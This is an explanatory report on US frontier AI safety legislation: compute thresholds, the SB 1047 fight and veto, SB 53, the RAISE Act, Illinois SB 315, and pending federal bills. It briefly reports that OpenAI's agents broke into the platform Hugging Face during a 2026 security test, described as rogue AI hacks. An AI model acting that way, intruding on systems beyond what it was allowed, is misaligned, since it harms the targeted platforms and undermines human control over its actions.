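# The Legislative Politics of AI Safety Bills

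## What is a frontier AI bill, and where do the main ones stand?

A frontier AI bill is a proposed law that places safety duties on the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. The bills aim mainly to prevent catastrophic harm. California's law, for example, sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage, from causes such as a biological weapon or a cyberattack that a model carries out with little human help. Other legislation covers deepfakes, hiring software and children's chatbots.

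California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a frontier AI law, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. Congress has enacted none, though its members were circulating three serious proposals at the start of December 2026.

### Which models count

A language model consists largely of weights, or parameters, which are numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. There are often hundreds of billions of them, and training adjusts them. Most of the leading US companies keep their weights secret and sell access to the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the model, and nobody can recall the copies.

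Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. People use the abbreviation FLOPs both for this total and for speed, measured in operations per second. Even *Toward a Federal Framework*, a detailed comparison of nine sets of rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), spells out FLOPs as a rate per second. Most US bills set their threshold at 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), a figure that goes back to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

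A rule of thumb gives the count for an ordinary language model: six operations per parameter for every token of training text, a token being a chunk of text a little shorter than the average word. Two of the six are the multiplication and addition by which a parameter contributes to the model's prediction. The other four or so go into working out how to adjust it afterwards. Take a model with 1 trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of text:

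6 × 10^12 × (1.7 × 10^13) = 1.02 × 10^26

That is just over the threshold. In real training, an Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10^14 operations per second. At that rate, one chip would need a little over 8,000 years to do this much computation, and a cluster of 25,000 would need a little under four months.

The rule is rough, and misapplying it can produce large errors. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those active parameters should be counted. If the trillion-parameter model above used a tenth of its parameters at a time, training it on the same text would take about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold. The rule also leaves out any training after the main run.

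### Compute, cost and revenue

Compute is a proxy for capability, which can't be measured before a model exists. Developers know roughly how many operations a training run will take before they pay for it, and models trained with more compute have generally been more capable.

A cost threshold is meant to exclude universities and small companies. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, combined a cost threshold with a compute threshold, covering models that took more than 10^26 operations and at least $100 million worth of computing to train. Michigan's H.B. 4668, still pending when CSIS examined it, relies on cost alone. It would cover a model that cost more than $5 million in compute if the developer had spent over $100 million on models in the previous year. CSIS reads this as an attempt to cover cheap but capable models such as R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

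Revenue thresholds are meant to put the heaviest duties on developers that can handle the paperwork. SB 53, the California law that followed the veto, reserves those duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The revenue test applies only to the category of "large" developers, so a smaller company that trains a frontier model still has some duties. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison of the state laws with a federal draft, describes this correctly, while CSIS mistakenly treats the figure as a condition for falling under the law at all. A revenue test has an obvious gap, since a laboratory can raise billions from investors and train a very large model before it sells anything.

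### Does the 10^26 line still catch the frontier?

Very few models may lie above the 10^26 threshold. According to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI, which makes outside estimates of training compute, listed only three in May 2026: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. Around fifteen more fell between 10^25 and 10^26.

On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that had advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10^26 operations. Public estimates of their compute had typically been too high.

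Whether the laws miss most of Anthropic's models depends on what each law counts. SB 53 counts the computing power used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (a stage that rewards a model for good answers) or other material modification. Kaplan's figure apparently includes these later stages too, which makes it comparable with SB 53's threshold. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, relayed a clarification to that effect from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish.

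The conclusion probably holds for individual models in California. A Claude model below SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations is not a "frontier model", however capable it is, and Anthropic owes no transparency report before releasing it. This is less certain for models that build on earlier ones, because the statute counts all the training behind a model and Anthropic may have calculated its totals differently. The inference is weaker for New York and Illinois. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that their laws use the same 10^26 figure, but the three states may not count later training in the same way. The European Union's AI Act also counts cumulative compute, but its strictest duties start at 10^25, which covers many models that the US laws miss.

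Anthropic could still be a frontier developer under SB 53, which applies that term to a company once it has trained, or started to train, one model above the compute threshold. Kaplan wrote "most", and Vladimir Nesov, commenting on backslashN's post, pointed out that this is consistent with the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more compute.

In his 2024 veto message, Newsom warned that smaller, specialized models might turn out to be as dangerous as the ones SB 1047 covered. The usual remedy is to let someone change which models a law covers. The European AI Office can designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk. SB 53 provides for regular recommendations on updating its definitions, and a federal draft of June 2026 would have done the same from 2028. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, still lists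 which companies to cover among the design choices facing California.

Kaplan was discussing a different measure, pretraining loss, which is how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that laboratories set themselves limits based on it. Pretraining loss would reflect efficiency gains that a count of operations misses, but not the effects of reinforcement learning, through which models learn much of their coding and scientific problem-solving.

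### What the bills require

Six kinds of duty or power come up again and again.

- A safety framework is a document in which the developer explains how it tests for severe risks, what level of risk it will accept and what it does to stay below that level.
- Incident reporting obliges the developer to notify a government agency of serious events by a deadline, which in California is 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and in New York 72 hours.
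- An audit brings in an outside organization to check whether the developer follows its framework and the law.
- Whistleblower protection forbids a company to punish employees who report dangers or violations to the authorities.
- Liability makes the developer answerable in court for harm that its model causes.
- A power to block release lets a government agency keep a model off the market if it judges the model too dangerous.

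The enacted state laws rely mainly on frameworks and incident reports, backed by fines. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, these fines can be up to $1 million per violation in California and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois. None of the newer state bills that CSIS examined kept SB 1047's most disputed requirement, that a developer be able to shut a model down completely.

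How much a duty achieves depends on its definitions. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the episode. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called the narrower scope a mistake. On November 18, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Office of the Governor of California, 2026) announced the state's next steps toward mandatory safety standards.

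### From draft to law

A proposal in Congress often begins as a discussion draft, a text with no legal standing that its drafters circulate for comment. It becomes a bill when a member introduces it and it receives a number. A committee may then hold hearings and a markup, the session at which members amend the text and vote on whether to send it on. Most bills get no further than committee. A bill that does still needs a place on the floor schedule before the full chamber can vote on it. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September.

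The second chamber must then pass the same text. The president, or the governor for a state bill, then signs or vetoes it. Legislators can override a veto, normally with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, but California's legislators did not override the veto of SB 1047.

A bill keeps its number as its text changes. California's SB 53 began without a requirement for outside evaluation, gained one in July 2025 and lost it before the final vote. In New York, the text can change even after the governor has agreed to sign, because governors there negotiate "chapter amendments", which are changes made through a second bill. The legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. The amended version dropped the original cost test and adopted California's thresholds, so the rules in the June text will never apply.

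SB 53 has applied since January 2026 (CSIS mistakenly gives January 2027). The RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027, according to the news site The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) that the Illinois audits begin a year later.

A federal law could undo much of this through preemption, the displacement of state laws on the same subject. The Great American AI Act, a draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA), would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June. States could still have regulated how people sell and use the models, but all three state frontier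 laws would have been at risk of preemption.

### The main bills on December 6, 2026

In July, Obernolte and Trahan turned part of their draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925; Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes its main contents as audits and transparency reports. In late August, Suhas Subramanyam, a House Democrat, was still pressing for a September markup and for new language on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Trahan has since produced a revised version without Obernolte's name.

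Two newer proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, joined the revised FRONTIER Act in the first days of December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares all three. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of model evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. None would preempt stronger state laws. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive, while the MONITOR Act amounts to a licensing system. The SAFE AI Act would go furthest, since it would also let the government require limits on how fast a company's models gain capabilities. Its sponsors had released an outline on November 19 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*).

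| Bill | Legislature and sponsor | Core duty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | California; Scott Wiener (D) | Safety protocol, outside audits, ability to shut a model down | Dead. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| SB 53 | California; Scott Wiener (D) | Published safety framework, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Law. Newsom signed it in September 2025; in force since January 2026 |
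| RAISE Act | New York; Alex Bores (D) and Andrew Gounardes (D) | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Law. Hochul signed it in December 2025; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| SB 315 | Illinois Senate bill | Safety framework, incident reports, annual independent audits | Law. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026; takes effect at the start of 2027, audits from 2028 |
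| Great American AI Act | US House; Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) | Safety framework, incident reports, licensed auditors; three-year preemption | Discussion draft of June 2026; not law. The FRONTIER Act grew out of it |
| FRONTIER Act, original (H.R. 9925) | US House; Obernolte (R) and Trahan (D) | Audits and transparency reports | Introduced July 2026; not law. No floor vote by mid-September |
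| FRONTIER Act, revised | US House; Trahan (D) | Independent evaluation of models; government power to block release | Text public; not law. Hashim and colleagues do not specify whether Trahan has formally introduced it |
| MONITOR Act | US Senate; Adam Schiff (D) | Government approval before release | Introduced; not law |
| SAFE AI Act | US House; Don Beyer (D), Sara Jacobs (D) and Celeste Maloy (R) | Government evaluators inside companies, binding safety standards, liability | Discussion draft; not introduced |

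The federal rows will soon be out of date, because the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then expires. Unless Congress moves unusually fast in December, the sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills in the new Congress, which Democrats will control. Hashim and colleagues note that even if the SAFE AI Act then passed as drafted, most of its measures would not take effect until 18 months later.

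## Who fought over California's SB 1047, and why was it vetoed?

State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024, when no American state had a frontier AI law. The largest developers had promised the White House and several foreign governments that they would test their models for dangerous capabilities, but nothing required them to do so. Wiener wanted to make the promises binding. According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*, he argued at hearings that nobody could tell who would run these companies in five years or what pressure for profit they would face.

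The bill met almost no resistance in the legislature at first. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (FastDemocracy, 2024) lists five votes between April and mid-June, and only one legislator voted no in any of them. That no vote came when the Senate passed the bill 32–1 on May 21.

The fight over SB 1047 came in the summer. Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, quotes Wiener admitting in July that he had not appreciated "how toxic the division is" between AI safety experts and venture capitalists. Some opponents had not been following the bill. In a letter of August 7, published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), their senior member, Zoe Lofgren, told Wiener that she had not expected it to move quickly.

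### What the final text required

The version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that reached the governor targeted "critical harms". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also covered damage on that scale from a model that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a crime if a person did it, as well as other harms of similar gravity. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

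The bill covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. A company that fine-tuned such a model (trained it further on new data) also counted as a developer if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million.

Before training, the developer had to protect the model against theft, build in the ability to shut it down, and write a "safety and security protocol", the bill's term for a safety framework. It had to publish the protocol, with trade secrets and dangerous details redacted, and show the attorney general the full version on request. Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model or use it internally.

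Further duties applied once a model was in use:

- an outside audit every year from 2026;
- an annual statement of compliance, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior;
- a report to the attorney general within 72 hours of learning of a safety incident.

Companies that rented out large computing clusters had to identify any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model.

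SB 1047 would have required developers to take "reasonable care", the ordinary standard of negligence law, not to guarantee that nothing would go wrong. Courts would have weighed the quality of a developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of companies with similar models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. A company that lagged behind its rivals would therefore have been easier to sue.

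SB 1047's penalties were high compared with those in later laws. If a violation hurt someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model with $100 million in computing costs, the maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million, while SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. The attorney general could also have sought damages, or asked a court for an injunction before any harm occurred.

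The Government Operations Agency, an existing department, would have written the rules for audits and, from 2027, updated the compute threshold every year, subject to the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models. The governor would have appointed five of the board's nine members. The agency could not have changed the $100 million floor, which would have risen only with inflation. The bill also called for a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups, if the legislature provided the money.

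### Ten rounds of amendments

The text changed ten times between March and August. Early drafts relied on a "positive safety determination". The law firm Foley & Lardner explained in *California proposes the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems* that a developer had to determine whether it could reasonably believe that a model had no hazardous capability and would not come close to having one, even after later modification. This was a demanding standard for a new kind of model. The final text replaced it with the duty of reasonable care.

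Wiener also narrowed the bill's reach. By July the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and in the final text the shutdown duty applied only to models a developer still controlled, so nobody had to recall downloaded copies. He thanked open-source developers for criticism that had led to amendments, The Markup reported, but their best-known allies remained opposed. Andrew Ng, the Stanford professor who founded the research group Google Brain, told Goldman that the changes had not addressed the concerns of people in technology.

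A change in June strengthened the bill's protection for whistleblowers. More than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google had complained in an open letter that whistleblower law protects people who report illegal acts, but many of the dangers that worried them were still legal. The Assembly's privacy committee, led by the Democrat Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, recommended wider protection. Under the final text, employees could report an unreasonably dangerous model even if their employer had broken no law. Bauer-Kahan voted for the bill in August. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed the letter, also supported the bill, though he thought it did not go far enough.

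Wiener made his biggest concessions in August, most of them at Anthropic's request. In June the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called this sort of regulation premature. In July the company offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it. It objected most to the Frontier Model Division, a planned state office whose guidance the state could have enforced before any harm occurred. Wiener removed the division, gave some of its powers to the Government Operations Agency, and restricted the attorney general's power to seek penalties before harm occurred. He also removed a requirement to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, which startup founders had read as a threat of jail. According to KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom's Desk as 'Ill-Informed'*, Wiener made the August changes largely to improve the bill's chances with lawmakers and Newsom during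 a budget deficit.

Anthropic partly changed its position. In an August 21 letter to Newsom, Anthropic (2024) described the new text as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" and said that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain. It still disliked the identity checks on cloud customers, the short deadline for incident reports, whistleblower clauses it thought could be abused, and the attorney general's power to seek injunctions. Amodei, who signed the letter, did not ask Newsom to sign the bill.

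The other main opponents still opposed the bill. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), two House Democrats from Silicon Valley, credited Wiener with "great improvements" in a letter of August 19 but asked the Assembly to reject the bill anyway. OpenAI (2024) headed its letter of August 21 "OPPOSE". In the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), eight business and policy groups argued that no amendment could fix a bill that regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. Wiener had been negotiating over the bill's enforcement and scope, but these opponents objected to its basic idea. Anthropic accepted that idea and was the only major critic he could win over by changing the details.

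### The two camps

In California, a bill's "sponsors" are outside organizations that help shape it and campaign for it. SB 1047 had three: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risk; Encode Justice, a youth movement; and Economic Security California Action, a progressive group interested in who benefits from technology.

| | For the bill | Against the bill |
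|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Elon Musk, owner of xAI; Anthropic, late and with reservations | OpenAI, Google, Meta |
| Investors and startups | Few prominent names | Andreessen Horowitz; Y Combinator, with more than 130 founders |
| Researchers | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio | Fei-Fei Li, Andrew Ng, Yann LeCun (then at Meta) |
| Politicians | Wiener and three Senate co-authors | Nancy Pelosi, eight House Democrats from California, San Francisco's mayor London Breed |
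| Organizations | The three sponsors; SAG-AFTRA, the screen actors' union | US Chamber of Commerce, R Street Institute, NetChoice, TechFreedom, Chamber of Progress and others |

Each camp included people who agreed on little else. Wiener told KQED that he and Musk dislike each other, but Musk had called for AI regulation for years and posted in late August that California should "probably" pass the bill. SAG-AFTRA took up the issue because its members feared that studios would copy their voices and faces, although a later letter from people in the industry also warned of catastrophe. The opponents included both free-market groups that oppose most technology regulation and Democrats such as Lofgren, who had helped write federal AI law.

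Hinton and Bengio, whose work underlies today's language models, gave the bill's supporters scientific credibility. In *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, Hinton recalled that no one training the early versions of these algorithms forty years ago, including him, foresaw how far they would go. He hoped AI would save lives through medicine, but he wanted a law "with real teeth" to deal with the risks and thought California was the natural place to start.

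The companies and investors mainly worried that the bill would hurt the industry. Google warned legislators that California would become one of the world's least favorable places to develop AI. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) predicted less investment and fewer new businesses. The startups in this coalition would not have had to comply, since they spend far less than $100 million on training. But they feared losing the free models they build on, because a company like Meta might stop releasing models if it were held responsible for how other people used them.

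Others objected to California acting at all. According to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that only a clear federal framework would keep the United States ahead of China. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticized a single provision of the bill. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for a veto on similar grounds in *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), calling the bill premature and a duplicate of federal work. Members of Congress also made this objection, and Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice answered them in an open reply, *Setting the Record Straight*. Gandhi found it surprising that legislators "mired in gridlock" over federal rules would try to stop a state from making its own.

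### Should the law regulate models or uses?

Many opponents of the bill accepted that AI needed some regulation but wanted it aimed at uses. A language model is a general-purpose tool that can check a contract or help write malicious code, and its developer can't foresee or police what millions of customers will do with it. The law usually handles such tools by punishing people who misuse them and setting rules for risky settings, such as hospitals. Ng told KQED that SB 1047 made a "fundamental mistake" in regulating the technology instead of harmful applications, and told Goldman that he would welcome rules against nonconsensual deepfake pornography. The R Street Institute coalition letter pointed out that California's legislature was already advancing bills against specific abuses, and that nobody had ever used such a model to cause mass casualties.

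Lofgren and Eshoo had a more technical objection, that compliance would depend on standards and tests that scientists had barely begun to develop. They preferred to prevent biological and chemical attacks through federal controls on the physical tools an attacker needs. They also doubted that a state could contain the risk, since anyone in California could download an open model released elsewhere. And if only a few large companies had to comply, those companies might come to dominate the regulator.

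Supporters answered that someone planning a biological attack would ignore a rule against misusing a chatbot, and that prosecution afterward would come too late for the victims. A developer, they argued, can test a model before anyone else has it, and is a known company that a court can reach. The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, described regulating use instead as letting companies build unsafe systems and then telling people what they may do with them, with no way to enforce it. Wiener saw the two approaches as compatible. He told Goldman that "You can't do everything in one bill" and that other California bills dealt with deepfakes and discrimination.

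Supporters also did not trust voluntary promises to last. Anthropic noted that nothing prevented a company from publishing misleading claims about its safety tests, and that some companies had no safety protocol. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, pointed out that a future president could cancel Biden's executive order on AI, and Donald Trump did so in January 2025.

Regulating how AI is used works better for some harms than for others. It works well where an identifiable business deploys the model, as in hiring or medicine. It does little to deter attackers who don't care about the law, and it is hard to see how it applies when no customer has misused anything, as when OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026. Lofgren and Eshoo may well have been right that controls on laboratory supplies would do more against biological weapons than SB 1047, but those controls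 wouldn't help against cyberattacks, which don't require a laboratory.

Their point about immature testing was harder to answer, because in 2024 a company could show reasonable care only by pointing to practices that it and its competitors were still developing. Anthropic agreed with that premise but concluded that the law should require every developer to have a plan, leave the details to the company, and let the prospect of liability push it to improve the plan. Whether that would have worked depended on how courts and auditors interpreted "reasonable care", but the veto kept the approach from being tried.

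### The final votes

The Assembly passed the bill 48–16 on August 28, 2024 (California State Assembly, *Assembly Journal*, 2024), and the Senate approved the Assembly's changes 30–9 the next day, according to FastDemocracy. Many accounts instead give 49–15 and 29–9, figures that come from press releases by Senator Scott Wiener's office, the first of which is *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*. These are probably same-day counts, since California legislators can sometimes add or change a vote after the roll call. An early KQED report gave the Assembly vote as 41–16.

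The Assembly vote did not follow party lines exactly. Seven Democrats joined nine Republicans in voting no, while two Republicans, Devon Mathis and Marie Waldron, voted yes. Speaker Robert Rivas, to whom Lofgren and Eshoo had addressed their appeal nine days earlier, also voted yes. Fifteen members did not vote. Overriding a veto would have taken 54 votes in the Assembly, six more than the bill received, and 27 in the Senate, where it had enough votes.

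### Newsom's reasons

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, one day before his deadline, and gave three main reasons in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024). He argued that because the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, it might give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialized ones became just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether a model was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. Finally, he said the bill was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading.

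Newsom rejected several of the opponents' other arguments. He wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he disagreed with anyone who saw no problem to solve. He said a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. Wiener wrote in a post quoted by Legal Dive that the veto left companies building a very powerful technology with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers".

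Newsom's first reason, that the bill left out small models, puzzled people on both sides because hardly anyone had asked for it to cover them. Opponents had spent months demanding that small models be exempt, and Wiener had written the $100 million floor into the bill to reassure them. Newsom was right about what the bill said, though. The Government Operations Agency could have lowered the compute threshold, but a cheap model would have stayed exempt however dangerous it was. The worry about thresholds has held up fairly well, though the Claude models that now fall below the compute threshold are not small or specialized.

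### Donors, Congress or the state economy?

Many of the bill's supporters did not believe the veto message and looked for other motives. They first suspected the influence of Ron Conway, a Silicon Valley investor and one of Newsom's closest allies. When Newsom faced a recall election in 2021, Conway gave $200,000 to the campaign to keep him in office and helped organize technology executives behind it. Supporters of SB 1047 later said anonymously that Conway had lobbied against the bill. They also pointed to two other well-connected opponents, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan. This is evidence that opponents had access to the governor and that he had reason to be grateful to Conway, but it doesn't show that any of them changed his mind.

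Newsom's choice of advisers is also suggestive. On the day of the veto, he named Fei-Fei Li, who had publicly opposed the bill, among the experts who would help the state write better rules. Li had also co-founded World Labs, a startup backed by Andreessen Horowitz. But she is one of the best-known AI researchers in California, and Newsom might have picked her for that reason alone.

The pressure from Congress is much better documented, since most of it came in public letters. Eight California Democrats in the House wrote to Newsom on August 15 to urge a veto. Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* called this a rare move. Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024) reported that Pelosi, the former House speaker, followed within days with a statement calling the bill "more harmful than helpful". Politico suggested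 that she had a personal motive, because Wiener might one day run against her daughter for Pelosi's seat. Pelosi denied that the bill had anything to do with elections.

Some of the letters' reasoning reappears in the veto message. Lofgren and Eshoo had complained that the bill lacked an evidentiary basis, and Newsom insisted that any California approach be based on "empirical evidence and science". In the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), Lofgren praised the decision and repeated her demand for empirical data. But she also repeated that the issue belonged to the federal government, a point on which Newsom had sided with Wiener. Her argument about evidence may have persuaded Newsom, or it may have given him a respectable reason for a veto he already intended.

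Of the three rival explanations, the economic one has the most direct support, because Newsom himself raised economic concerns, in some cases well before the lobbying peaked. At a symposium on generative AI in May, he warned that California could put itself in "a perilous position" if it overregulated or chased "a shiny object", though he also spoke of an obligation to lead. His veto message opens its argument with the claim that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and returns twice to the danger of holding back innovation. The economic explanation also overlaps with the other two, because the investors and the members of Congress were both telling him that the bill would hurt California's technology industry.

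The most useful evidence about the veto came a year later, when Newsom signed SB 53. That law also covers models based on the computation used to train them, regardless of the setting in which people use them, so two of his three objections to SB 1047 apply to it too. Unless he had changed his mind, those two objections alone can't have decided the veto. SB 53 leaves out SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, its shutdown requirement, its compulsory audits, and its penalties that grow with the cost of training. It also followed a report from experts Newsom had appointed. He could therefore have signed it because he had wanted better evidence, or mainly because it cost the industry less.

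## Which claims about SB 1047 were wrong, and what did they change?

Much of the fight over SB 1047 was about what its text meant. Two days before the veto, *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024), published by the Washington think tank Brookings, examined four claims that opponents had spread: that developers would have to prove their models harmless, that founders could go to jail over paperwork, that the shutdown requirement would cover copies outside a developer's control, and that the bill covered small startups. It found the shutdown claim ambiguous and called the other three misrepresentations.

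Those verdicts are mostly correct. But the two sides were often arguing about different drafts, and two of the claims had some basis in the early August text. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) printed the June 5 text with its own changes marked, so readers can follow the disputed clauses.

| Clause | June 5 text | After the June 20 amendment | Final text |
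|---|---|---|---|
| Standard of safety | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
| Penalty for lying in a certification | Perjury | Perjury | Civil liability |
| Models a developer must be able to shut down | Copies on computers held by the developer or a cluster operator, with an exception for some licenses | "A covered model", plus derivatives "controlled by a developer" | Only models and derivatives the developer controls |
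| Fine-tuning that shifts responsibility to a new developer | More than 25 percent of the original training compute | At least 3 × 10^25 operations | At least 3 × 10^25 operations, costing more than $10 million |

### Did developers have to prove their models safe?

The journalist Garrison Lovely reports in *Lies and deception* that Andreessen Horowitz claimed developers would have to "prove that their models can't possibly be used" for hazardous purposes. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* used the word "guarantee".

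The claim that SB 1047 required certainty about a model's safety was false. The bill asked for "reasonable assurance", which it defined as not meaning "full certainty or practical certainty". The confusion probably came from the safety determination in the early drafts, which was an optional exemption. A developer that could make the determination before training was excused from most of the duties. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* presented it as mandatory for every developer of a covered model.

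The California Chamber of Commerce made a better criticism of the exemption by pointing out that nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. It went too far in concluding that the bill would stop companies from training frontier models, since companies without the exemption could still have trained them by following the safety rules. But the committee agreed that the timing was confusing and removed the exemption in June.

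Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made the legal case more carefully in an August 2 letter to Wiener. The firm's lawyers pointed out that the bill defined "reasonable assurance" only by what it was not. That was a fair complaint about a phrase with little history in the courts. The phrase was replaced with "reasonable care", a standard judges have applied for centuries. Brookings concluded that the change probably made the bill less demanding but more predictable.

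### Could founders go to jail?

In a letter that many startup founders signed, Y Combinator warned that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The Alliance for the Future, an advocacy group, went further in a call to action. According to Mowshowitz's *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?*, it warned that a new state office would have "police powers" and could jail developers for the "thoughtcrime" of doing AI research.

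Both claims were false. Until August, the bill would have required a senior executive to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, but perjury in California means stating something you know to be untrue. Wiener (2024) wrote in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that "Good faith mistakes are not perjury." The June 5 text also explicitly protected one kind of honest mistake. A developer that wrongly claimed the exemption in good faith would still have complied with that clause if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model until it met the other requirements.

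Andreessen Horowitz had said only that the bill would create "civil and in some cases criminal liability". That was literally true, because an executive who lied could have faced charges, but it was misleading as a warning to ordinary startups.

In the August letter, the firm argued that executives would have to swear to uncertain judgments, such as how much harm a model might cause and how likely its safeguards were to fail. It feared that executives would be prosecuted for leaving out some remote danger. A wrong forecast isn't a lie, so it wouldn't be perjury, although Brookings notes that some people worried about an ambitious prosecutor. The firm was more convincing when it predicted that lawyers would advise companies to list every conceivable risk, which would make the certifications less informative.

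The switch from perjury to civil liability in August may have made little practical difference, because Mowshowitz found only a handful of perjury prosecutions in California in 2022.

### The shutdown clause and Fei-Fei Li's op-ed

The dispute over the shutdown duty was closer. The version Mowshowitz defended in May applied the duty to copies on computers in the "custody, control, or possession of a person". Mowshowitz took the person to be the developer, which was surely the intention, but the clause didn't specify that. The June 5 text named the developer but also named anyone operating a computing cluster. It exempted models whose license the owner had not granted "on a discretionary basis", apparently to protect open releases. Brookings therefore overstated the case in saying that the earlier versions "unambiguously" required developer control.

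The June 20 amendment was meant to exempt copies outside the developer's control, but its wording was unclear. It limited the duty to derivatives "controlled by a developer", and derivatives included unmodified copies, so a downloaded copy should have been exempt. However, the same definition separately listed "a covered model" without that limit. Andreessen Horowitz argued that the duty therefore applied to every covered model, whether or not the developer controlled it. This was a fair reading, though a court might well have rejected it because the committee had recorded its intention to exclude copies the developer didn't control. Wiener was still wrong to tell the firm in July that the amendment made the limit "crystal clear".

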